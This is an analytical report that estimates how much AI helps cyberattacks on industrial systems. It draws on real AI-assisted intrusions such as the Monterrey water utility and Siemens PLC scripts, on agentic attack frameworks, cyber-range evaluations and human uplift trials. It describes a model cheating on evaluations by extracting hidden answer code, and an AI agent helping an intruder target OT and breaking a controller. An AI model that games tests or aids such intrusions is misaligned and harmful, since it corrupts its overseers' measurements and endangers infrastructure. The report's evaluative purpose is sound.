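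The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method. Plant owners must report certain faults. An analyst enters the failures that happened into a risk model of that plant, then calculates the probability that the remaining safeguards would have failed too. An event generally counts as a precursor if that probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000. In 1996, for example, a transformer fault during a storm cut off outside power to a reactor at the Catawba plant, and a breaker kept one backup generator from supplying its circuits for almost two and a half hours. The core was unharmed, and the calculated probability was 2 in 1,000.

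Adding the scores gives an expected number of accidents. For the seven most recent significant precursors on the NRC's list, from 1985 to 2002, the total is 0.031. None of those events damaged a reactor core, so an analyst could learn almost nothing from a simple count of core damage.

Counts of near misses also reveal changes in safety. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counts 74 near misses, or "precursors", from 2015 to 2024, while an earlier NRC report counted 138 over ten years. A fall that large is very unlikely to be chance, although changes in the method or the number of reactors could explain part of it. The number of core-damage accidents could not have shown an improvement because it was zero throughout.

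The 74 precursors carry only about as much information on total risk as five equally serious ones, though, because two events account for about 65 per cent of the total risk in Hunter's data. A standard formula for effective sample size divides the square of the total score by the sum of the squared scores. If the two events have equal scores and the other 72 share the rest equally, the result is 1 / (2 × 0.325² + 72 × 0.0049²) ≈ 4.7. Less equal scores would lower it.

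An analyst could score blocked attacks and unused tools the same way. The scores below are invented, and each has a low and a high value that a reasonable person might defend.

| Event | What still had to happen | Low | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industroyer2, discovered before any blackout | Malware runs and opens the right breakers | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Larger Polish heat and power plant | Destructive program gets past security software and heating stops | 0.05 | 0.5 |
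| Volt Typhoon next to a water utility's control network | Group decides to attack, crosses over and sends harmful commands | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| PIPEDREAM, with no known victim | Attackers choose, enter and learn a plant, then use the tool | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Total | | 0.26 | 1.8 |

Ordinary counts leave out all four events. Ginter and colleagues, for instance, excluded the Polish attacks from their statistics because the power stayed on. Scoring the events recovers some of that information, but the totals differ by a factor of seven, while the Poisson interval for eight attacks spans a factor of less than five. On these numbers, scoring includes more events but doesn't make the estimate more precise.

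The NRC's scores are more reliable because it has a model of each plant and long experience of how often pumps and generators fail. Nobody has comparable data on how often an intruder next to a control network manages to cross into it. Attackers, unlike generators, also adapt after a failure. The intruders at the Polish plant came back the same day with a modified program. The NRC leaves security-related reports out of its own precursor programme, which may be a sign that the method is less suited to attacks.

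Even so, the method would be worth trying, because an analyst would have to state which steps remained and how likely each one was, and critics could dispute the steps one at a time. An effect of AI would also show up in these estimates. If four steps remain and each has a 50 per cent chance of success, the attack succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If AI raises each chance to 70 per cent, the figure is 24 per cent, so a modest improvement at every step almost quadruples the attack's chance of success.

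### Which source to use for which quantity

| Source | What it measures | Observations | Before widespread AI use? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with physical effects | Frequency | 57 in 2025 | Only the earlier years | Failed attempts, and usually the method |
| Industrial ransomware victims | Frequency | 3,300 in 2025 | No | Whether production stopped |
| CISA and Coast Guard tests | Common ways in | 143 | Mostly | Physical effects |
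| CISA red teams | Time to reach each stage | Two described here | The 2022 test | Effects on OT |
| SWaT | Response of a process to attack | 36 attacks on one plant | Yes | Breaking in and learning the plant |
| Aurora | Whether damage is possible | One | Yes | Everything before the final commands |
| Pwn2Own Miami | Expert skill at finding flaws | 53 flaws in 2022 and 2023 | Mostly | Preparation time and failures |
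| RAND's exploit study | Time to write an exploit | More than 200 | Yes | Finding the flaw |
| KELA's access prices | Cost of entry | More than 1,000 offers | Yes | Specific targets and OT |
| Scored near misses | Frequency of rare attacks | Four in the example | Varies | Attempts that nobody noticed |

The incident counts are the best source for how often a cyberattack stops an industrial company's operations, but they can't supply a rate for deliberate damage to a grid or a water plant. Near-miss scoring is the only method here that could narrow down that rate, and it first needs a proper list of near misses.

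Red-team tests are the best source for how long an intrusion takes, but only up to the edge of the control network. Adding the red team's two weeks to the last 16 days of the Kyiv attack gives about a month, but this omits the time needed to find a path into the control network, which is where the red team got stuck.

The price of access is the best evidence on cost. It comes from a market with many sales offers, and it applies to attackers who couldn't break in themselves. Skill is the hardest to measure because red teams, contests and testbeds mostly involve experts, so they show what capable people can do without AI but not how novices would do. Timing people of different abilities on the same tasks as AI models would measure this better.

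Nearly all the good data cover the part of an attack that takes place on a company's office network. If AI makes breaking into companies much easier, the price of access to their networks should fall unless demand rises just as fast, and anyone who follows the criminal forums where access is sold could see the drop. But there is no market price for knowledge of how a particular treatment plant runs.

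## Real intrusions in which attackers used AI

Nobody sells knowledge of how a particular treatment plant runs, so it would matter a good deal if AI could supply it to attackers. In January 2026, an attacker with no evident knowledge of industrial systems broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attacker, who relied on two commercial AI models, apparently never reached the utility's operational technology but left unusually good records of the attempt.

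### The Monterrey water utility

The intrusion was part of a larger campaign. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* reports Gambit Security's finding that a single operator broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group instead. One person working for two months would have spent about a week on each agency, while four people would have spent nearly a month of labour on each. SC Media reported that Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute had dismissed the reported breach.

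Gambit asked Dragos to examine the intrusion at the water utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 recovered files, most of them AI-generated malicious scripts. The attacker used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and write the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to process stolen data and present the results in Spanish. Claude wrote the central tool, a 17,000-line script with 49 modules, all built on publicly available techniques, for tasks such as stealing passwords and searching databases.

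SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the attacker asked for a broad survey of the internal network, not specifically for OT. Claude found a server that passed data between industrial equipment and office systems, classified it as valuable and recommended it as a priority target. It then researched the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data elsewhere. Dragos found no evidence of a breach of the OT.

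A person could probably have learned what the server did by searching for the name of its software. But an attacker who had come for government records might never have bothered, so without AI the server may have gone unnoticed. It therefore makes little sense to measure AI's effect here in hours saved. Dragos describes the effect as making OT more visible to attackers already inside an office network, which fits the evidence well.

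The attempt ended at the edge of the control network, where CISA's red team also got stuck in its three-month test. It is unclear how much we can learn about AI from this, because the outcome depended on the utility's password. A default password let attackers through at the smaller Polish heat and power plant.

*AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), from WaterISAC, the water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that AI shortens the time between a first break-in and a possible effect on operations. The case supports this only up to the first attempt on the OT, because it provides no evidence on how long the remaining steps would have taken.

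### What "days or weeks" rests on

Dragos reports that AI cut tool development in the Monterrey intrusion from "days or weeks" to hours. Dragos gives no source for the "days or weeks" and describes no comparable attacker who worked without AI. The figure presumably reflects its analysts' experience. They investigate intrusions for a living, so their judgment has some value as an estimate of uplift, but it isn't a measurement.

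The range is also wide. If "hours" means six hours, and "days or weeks" means anything from two working days (16 hours) to four working weeks (160 hours), the uplift could be anywhere from about 3 to 27. Dragos gives a development time for only one tool, a separate program for controlling compromised machines, which went from a basic version to a professional one in two days. If a person would have needed three days for that, the uplift was only 1.5.

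None of the historical cases supplies the missing baseline. Symantec's figure of six months for Stuxnet and Mandiant's of two months for the 2022 attack in Ukraine are both for sabotage of specific equipment. RAND's median of 22 days is for exploits of undisclosed flaws, whereas Claude's script relied on known techniques. Nobody recorded how long the older attackers spent putting together ordinary intrusion tools, and some, such as those in Kyiv in 2016, hardly needed to because they could use existing programs.

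An experienced intruder without AI might have done the same in Monterrey with existing tools collected in an afternoon. A programmer writing 100 lines a day would need 170 working days, or about eight months, to write 17,000 lines. The first comparison is better for estimating uplift, because an attacker without AI has to achieve the same result, not produce the same script. "Days or weeks" is a reasonable guess for someone of moderate skill who has to adapt other people's tools, but it is probably too long for an expert.

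Dragos also says that Claude recognised the OT-adjacent server within hours of the attacker's entry into the network, and that mapping a network by hand typically takes considerably longer. The durations in the historical cases are a misleading baseline for estimating this uplift. Volt Typhoon took nine months to reach a similar server at a water utility, more than a thousand times as long as Claude's six hours, but it was trying to stay hidden for years and may have known from the first day what it was looking for.

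### AI-generated scripts aimed at Siemens controllers

In May 2026, Dragos reported seeing no new capability specific to industrial systems. On 19 August, the US agencies NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA published *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that describes attackers using AI to write programs for industrial controllers. It concerns a widely used family of PLCs made by the German company Siemens.

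The agencies report that attackers used internet scanning services to find exposed controllers and exploited default or weak login settings. The attackers ran AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. These scripts could read and change data on the controllers, and the agencies report that the attackers did both.

The agencies infer that the attackers were "likely" studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later, but say only that the changes to data were "potentially" for testing or preparation. They name no victim in the advisory and report no physical effect. They mention equipment damage and safety incidents only as possibilities.

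The advisory also says that AI is "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time needed to develop such scripts, but it gives no figure for either. Its technical section doesn't explain how the agencies knew that AI had generated the scripts. FrostyGoop, the nearest historical comparison, shows that someone could already build this kind of tool by 2023, but nobody knows how long it took, so the claim of a dramatic reduction can't be checked.

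Greig (2026) notes in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* that the August advisory does not attribute the activity to anyone. The agencies had warned in July that hackers linked to Iran were targeting controllers from several manufacturers, including Siemens, and some attacks on American water utilities a few weeks before the advisory had physical effects. An analyst who combined those attacks with the activity in the advisory would record an AI-assisted attack that caused flooding, which none of these accounts reports.

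Experts disagree about what the scripts change. Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests industrial security, told Greig that the second half of such an operation takes little effort once the first half is done. That seems right for locking operators out of an exposed controller, but it seems to understate the difficulty of causing planned physical damage. Programming errors spoiled the Kyiv and TRITON attacks at that stage. Benny Czarny, who heads the security company OPSWAT, agreed that AI makes such scripts much easier to write. In Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), he argued that the main lesson was still to remove attackers' path to the equipment.

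### The official warnings of autumn 2026

The warnings that followed mostly concern agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs in which a language model breaks a goal into steps, runs hacking tools and uses the results to select the next step. The most prominent one, ARTEX, appeared in July 2026 as an open-source tool for authorised security testing. Attackers were using it by August. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies continued to spread.

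An FBI alert of 13 November, reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), lists energy and manufacturing among the sectors that attackers had targeted with ARTEX. According to the alert, some intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. CISA's red team needed about two weeks inside a network to gain similar control. Dividing two weeks by three hours gives an uplift of more than 100.

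Comparing the three-hour cases directly with the red team's exercise would be a serious mistake. Those cases come from a campaign in which a group that Microsoft links to China abused the identities of a software supplier's applications to get into customers' systems. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the group's AI agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' cloud accounts. Among that many attempts, a few would probably be quick with or without AI. The red team had one target and no compromised supplier.

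According to the same article, another group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in October and planted malware at nine of them, or fewer than 5 per cent. These figures are more useful because they include the number of attempts, which is rarely known and is missing for the older industrial attacks. There is no matching figure for the same group without ARTEX.

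On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that the AI frameworks used in these attacks worked faster and searched more thoroughly than human attackers without them, and cost little to run. They exploited no new kinds of weakness. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the agency warned that future ones might be stealthier.

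A rise in AI-assisted attacks doesn't necessarily mean a rise in total attacks, because attackers may be switching tools. If there are 100 intrusions each month and the share involving AI grows from 5 to 40 per cent, AI-assisted intrusions rise eightfold while the total stays the same. Three weeks before the NCSC's report, officials said AI was helping people find many more software flaws, but that they had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The total may have grown since then, but the published statements aren't enough to tell whether it has.

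The US warnings are no more precise. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November, says that the agency has responded to "numerous" incidents involving these tools, including some at critical infrastructure organisations. It says that attacks have changed in speed and scale, but not in the techniques used or the flaws targeted. The alert doesn't separate attempts from successful break-ins, and *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that a CISA spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies were affected.

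The most recent warning is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. ("Super intelligence" here means AI; an executive order requires the term, according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026).) The FBI says that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October, but it names no victims.

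These warnings use "critical infrastructure" broadly. The FBI's list of sectors includes government and law enforcement, and the activity the FBI describes is testing logins, probing web applications and attacking cloud accounts, none of which involves a PLC. An AI-assisted theft of data from a power company's cloud account would count as an attack on critical infrastructure, but it would provide very little evidence about how hard it is to cause a blackout.

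NCSC's *Cyber chief*, from November, forecasts in its headline that the UK will face AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. This forecast isn't evidence of what attackers have already done.

### Old and new cases came to light differently

Even if the durations of the AI-assisted intrusions were known exactly, dividing the historical durations by them wouldn't measure uplift, because the two groups of cases became public in different ways.

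| Group | How cases usually come to light | What this favours |
|---|---|---|
| Historical cases | Physical damage or disruption, or a malware sample | Attacks that got far, and attackers who built special tools |
| AI-assisted cases | AI companies' logs, attackers' exposed servers, and victims who notice unusually fast activity | Attempts at any stage, careless attackers, and users of commercial models |

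The Mexican campaign became public only because Gambit recovered materials from servers the attacker controlled. Unit 42 discovered a backend interface that attackers had used for troubleshooting in similar activity up to June 2026. The FBI's December warning describes scripts found on attackers' infrastructure. In all three cases, investigators could see work that had caused no damage. If the Monterrey attacker had secured the servers properly, the failed login attempts might never have become public.

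AI companies' own records are the other main source. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. In an earlier case Anthropic disclosed, attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including chemical manufacturers, and Claude carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the work, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. These records would miss anyone who runs an open model on their own computers. The NCSC says that cheap open models are one reason for the recent rise, so the records could miss many attackers.

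A hypothetical example shows how much this difference can distort a comparison. Suppose AI has no effect. Of every 100 campaigns, 90 fail after one month at the edge of the control network, and ten cause a blackout after ten months. The historical record contains only the ten blackouts, so its average campaign lasts ten months. AI companies' logs contain all 100 campaigns, which last 1.9 months on average (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10). Someone comparing the two averages would wrongly conclude that AI had made attackers about five times faster.

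A similar distortion would affect comparisons of attackers' skill. The older cases overrepresent teams able to cause a blackout or build special malware, while the newer ones overrepresent people who trusted a commercial chatbot with their plans. AI would therefore appear to have lowered the skill an attack requires, even if both kinds of attacker had always existed.

Another problem with speed is that investigators partly use it to recognise AI. The FBI lists fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent. An attacker who asks a model for advice and then types slowly by hand would show neither sign, so investigators might well classify the intrusion as ordinary. The cases labelled as AI-assisted will then be fast largely because of how investigators identify them.

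One advantage of the new cases is that an attacker's conversations with a model can show when each task began, what failed and how often the attacker tried again. Symantec had to guess at Stuxnet's development from the finished program. If Gambit and the AI companies published these timings without the harmful content, analysts could measure how long each stage of an AI-assisted attack takes much more accurately than they can for any historical attack, though they would still need a baseline to estimate uplift.

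The most promising source for a comparison would be intrusions that came to light in the same way during the same months. CISA presumably responded to break-ins with and without these frameworks in autumn 2026, and could publish how long attackers took to reach the same stage in each kind. This would avoid comparing a cloud intrusion in 2026 with a blackout in 2016, but it would still be imperfect because attackers who choose AI may differ in skill from those who don't.

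### Which stages AI has helped with

| Stage of an industrial attack | Has AI helped in a real case? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Surveying targets and entering office or cloud networks | Yes | ARTEX campaigns and the Mexican agencies |
| Exploring the network and stealing passwords or data | Yes | Monterrey |
| Recognising a possible route to OT | Yes | Monterrey |
| Crossing into OT from an office network | Tried and failed | Monterrey |
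| Writing programs that communicate with controllers | Yes | Siemens advisory |
| Testing those programs on controllers | Probably | Siemens advisory, partly by inference |
| Working out which commands would do harm in a particular plant | Not seen | Attackers read data from Siemens controllers, but the agencies don't say that AI interpreted it |
| Getting past safety systems | Not seen | None |
| Causing a physical effect | Not seen | AI's role in the summer 2026 water attacks is unknown |

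In the campaigns that investigators had documented by December, humans still chose the targets and oversaw the work, according to The Hacker News.

Nearly all the confirmed help from AI comes in the first half of an attack, where past attackers already had adequate skills. This suggests that AI has so far done more to increase how many people and attempts reach the edge of a control network than to help anyone beyond it. The Siemens scripts are the main exception, and they are most useful against controllers exposed to the internet, which attackers can reach without crossing that edge.

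The absence of observed AI use is weakest as evidence about the stage of an attack that matters most. An attacker who wanted AI to interpret stolen plant diagrams would do it away from the victim's network. If the attacker ran an open model on a private computer, the work would leave no trace in the victim's logs or an AI company's, and investigators would learn of it only if they recovered the computer. Researchers can examine this kind of help directly through laboratory tests on controllers, but those tests can't show how many attackers are already getting it.

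## Experiments on AI models and on people using them

Experiments can provide the baseline that real intrusions lack. Researchers give the same task to people and to AI models, or to people with and without AI, and record every attempt. The time a human expert needs for a task is called its human baseline. It is more reliable than any figure from the historical cases because researchers know when the work started and how many people failed. But the tasks are much smaller than an attack on a power grid.

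### Measuring models in human hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete on its own with a given chance of success, measured by how long a human expert would need. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI assigns a human time to each of a set of small hacking tasks, runs the model on all of them, and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 16 minutes.

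AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and AISI has few timed attempts at any of the six. The human baseline is therefore least reliable for the tasks that most resemble a real attack.

In February 2026, AISI estimated that the best models' time horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months. Leaving out any single model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but that check can't reveal errors in the human completion times.

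If all the human completion times were double their true values, every horizon would also be doubled, and the doubling time would not change. Errors that are proportionally larger for longer tasks would change it. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, a horizon takes 23.5 months to rise from 15 minutes to 8 hours, which is five doublings. If experts need only four hours for the "eight-hour" tasks, the horizon has doubled only four times in that period, and the doubling time is 5.9 months.

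A separate study by the research firm Lyptus, using ten professional experts and 291 tasks, found that models' horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The study also found that raising one model's computing budget from two million to ten million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes) lengthened its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, which equals ten months of progress at that rate of doubling. How much an attacker is willing to spend can therefore matter as much as which model they choose.

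The best models are already too capable for the method to measure well. Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt. The research non-profit METR (2026) had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated on some tests, in one case by extracting hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated the model's horizon for a 50 per cent success rate at 11.3 hours (with an interval from 5 to 40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success.

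### Two simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for testing longer attacks, in which people or models attempt many steps in sequence. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a small company network with about 20 machines. The attacker starts inside the network and needs 32 steps to take it over completely, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish this range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a later version had finished it in 6 of 10. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 37 per cent of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that the later version was better.

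The second range, "Cooling Tower", is more relevant to infrastructure. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-network part. AISI pointed out that this failure didn't show whether the model was bad at attacking OT, because it never got that far. The later version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from 7 to 65 per cent.

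A model working alone has crossed from a simulated office network into industrial equipment and finished the attack. The attacker at the Monterrey water utility, who used an older model, failed to make that crossing. But AISI's engineers built Cooling Tower with a route from the office network to the equipment. A real utility may have no such route, or one that depends on a password nobody can guess.

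AISI's estimate that a person would need 20 hours to complete the cyber range The Last Ones also looks low for a real network. CISA's red team needed two weeks to gain similar control. One tester working full time would have put in 80 hours over those two weeks, and a team would have put in more. If an analyst divided the red team's time by a model's time on the range, much of the apparent uplift would come from the range being easier.

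Attackers may soon be able to get the capabilities of today's best models from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the leading open models trailed the best models by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. A full run on a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model got much less far, so these prices are a poor guide to the cost of a successful attack.

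### Harder networks and active defenders

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the IT network of a company that produces sensitive commercial research, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Despite its name, it doesn't simulate an industrial plant. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the range has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted attack route.

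EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 11, with a technical fault stopping its twelfth run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run at 5 hours 18 minutes and its computing cost at about $50. It adds that a setup error had given the model a head start, no security team was watching, and AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards.

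Twelve successes in a row imply a success rate of at least 78 per cent on this network. Repeating the test reduces the influence of luck but does not show how the model would do on other networks, so Zero Energy is a single case, as the Kyiv blackout is. The Zero Energy result proves that a model can break into a fairly secure network without human help. That is enough to justify the National Cyber Security Centre's call for organisations to reassess their resilience, which Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

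On other tests, models still have room to improve. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 per cent of those rated Hard, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, Elite.

Some researchers have added defenders, usually other AI models. In the better of two sessions in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI attacker took just over four hours to take over 11 of the 13 machines it had discovered in a simulated company network. In tests with AI defenders, one arrangement kept the attacker from every target and cost a fraction as much as another. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that attackers' success fell to between 0 and 55 per cent when an automated defender closed connections and changed network rules during the attack. Alias Robotics sells such technology,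 so it has an interest in good results, but an active defender very likely makes some difference.

A water company might hesitate to use a defender like this near its controllers, because closing the wrong connection could leave operators unable to monitor their pumps. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tests an AI defender in a more realistic setting, with two ranges that combine office networks and physical control systems, one for power distribution and one for a water tank. The attacker can reach the control systems only through a gateway, and the defender has to infer the attacker's progress from signs on the network. These ranges would also suit attack experiments, although the results would depend on how good the defender is.

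### Planning attacks on industrial systems

*AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the security company Frenos tested whether ten models could plan an industrial attack. Frenos gave the models information about potential targets and asked them to work out the steps to specific objectives. The study included nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts at a complete plan. Three models succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of their attempts. Three others, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9 to 31.9 per cent.

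With around 250 attempts per model, the gap is too wide to be due to chance. But Frenos is a vendor, and because it didn't name the models, outsiders can't repeat the test or find out why some frontier models did so badly. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2 per cent, higher than all three of those frontier models. Frenos says its setup was simple and that a better one might have raised the scores.

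Uplift also depends on what attackers could do without the model, so a score of 90 per cent doesn't measure it. If experienced engineers produce successful plans 95 per cent of the time, a model that scores 90 per cent would help them little, but it could help a novice enormously. A plan that is graded as successful can also fail in practice. The plan behind the 2016 Kyiv attack might well have earned full marks, even though a programming error kept the attack from disabling the relays.

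*Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) describes an October 2025 contest, run by Dragos, in which an AI agent from Alias Robotics competed against human teams to solve industrial security puzzles for points. The agent was in first place after seven to eight hours, then paused after 24 hours and finished sixth. It collected its first 10,000 points at 1,846 points an hour, while the five best human teams averaged 1,347. That is about 1.4 times as fast, or 5.4 hours for 10,000 points instead of 7.4. The agent's advantage over unaided people could be larger if some of the human teams also used AI. However, the puzzles had clear questions and known answers, which an intruder in a treatment plant wouldn't have.

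### Claude and an industrial controller

In September 2026, Forescout published a test on real industrial equipment. Its researchers already had a working attack on one PLC made by the German company WAGO, and tested whether Claude could adapt it to a similar PLC. They gave Claude the original attack, the second PLC's software and the PLC itself.

Claude succeeded only with a lot of help from a researcher, who steered it away from dead ends and corrected false leads. Daniel dos Santos, a vice-president at Forescout, told Cybersecurity Dive that the AI needed the researcher's help "to focus on what to exploit and how". The first model the team used, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could crash the controller but not take control of it, so the team switched to the stronger Opus 4.6. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in fees. When the team asked Claude to extend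 the attack, it permanently disabled the controller by mistake.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the first part faster and more cheaply without AI. Nobody tested this, so the uplift is unknown and could be negative. At the $15,000 a month assumed earlier for skilled labour, the researcher's 8.5 hours cost about $800, which brings the total for the final stage to roughly $1,340. AI saved money only if the researcher would have needed more than 14 hours without it. RAND's median of 22 days for writing an exploit can't be used to estimate that time, because Forescout started with a working attack on a similar device.

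The test is out of date in one respect, because stronger models have appeared since Opus 4.6. The lesson from the broken controller may last longer. The team had to replace the device on its workbench, but breaking it in a plant would have alerted the operators and ended any plan that depended on controlling it. That might still have satisfied an attacker who only wanted disruption.

The accident could also distort incident counts. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents lists it as *AI-Assisted Exploit Development Destroys Industrial Hardware in PLC Security Test* (2026), so an analyst searching the monitor for AI-related damage to industrial equipment would have to exclude it by hand.

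### People with and without AI

The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets to use AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, which AISI commissioned from RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each made up of several linked challenges. The challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws. Half of the participants could use AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

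Most of the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which Aguirre and colleagues interpret as a sign that AI helped them get started more than it helped them with every step.

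These results don't show that AI was useless. If 20 per cent of people succeed without AI, a trial of 157 people has a good chance of detecting an effect only if AI raises that to about 40 per cent. Smaller trials give less precise estimates. If a trial had 78 novices, half of them with AI, and success rose from 20 per cent without AI to 38 per cent with it, the 95 per cent interval for the gain would run from −2 to 38 percentage points. AI could therefore have slightly lowered the success rate or nearly tripled it.

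Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, but neither difference was statistically significant. Comparing only finishers also creates a selection problem like the one in the historical cases, even though people were assigned to groups at random, because AI can change who finishes. Suppose ten people finish in four hours each without AI. With AI, ten equally able people finish in one hour each, and ten weaker people who would otherwise have failed finish in five hours each. The average time with AI is three hours, so AI appears to make people 1.3 times as fast, even though it made the abler people four times as fast.

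Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 per cent of them needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore estimates uplift from public models with safeguards on, while AISI's Zero Energy test shows what a model can do without them.

The AI half of the trial was out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude run commands itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had eight hours and almost never completed the harder ones.

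Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. That seems likely, because their prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, but they ran the tests themselves and didn't recruit new novices. Once, a model also built on progress that a different model had left on the target, which would make its task easier than the one people faced.

The trial's results for people working without AI remain much more useful than its other results. Researchers can compare each new model with this 2025 baseline, as long as the challenges stay the same and nobody publishes the solutions. Repeating the trial would be harder, because skilled participants who have never relied on AI are becoming difficult to find.

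Contests have many more participants, but the participants choose whether to use AI. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges, where 958 human-only teams and 120 teams using AI agents each attempted at least one challenge. According to MSSP Alert, teams using AI were 1.4 times as fast overall and 4.1 times as fast when they included highly skilled people. They solved 27 per cent of the challenges, compared with 16 per cent for the best human-only teams. Teams that sign up with an AI agent may be more capable or more determined, so some of this difference may not be uplift.

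The contest and the trial also produced different results on who benefits most. Novices seemed to gain more than technical participants in the trial, but experts gained the most in the contest. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), which observed people at an in-person event, found that experts wrote more detailed prompts and that novices' poor prompts led to errors and failed tasks. This may explain the contest result. If newer agents succeed with plain prompts, as they did for Sperisen and colleagues, novices could catch up, at least on tasks an agent can finish alone.

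### What the tests leave out

Most of these tests don't penalise the attacker for conspicuous actions. AISI says its ranges impose no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. Suppose each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones had a 5 per cent chance of alerting a defender who then removed the attacker. A model that succeeds in 60 per cent of undefended runs would succeed in only 12 per cent of defended ones. If it worked more carefully and the chance per step were 1 per cent, it would succeed in 43 per cent. Scores from an undefended range can't be used to determine which figure is closer to reality.

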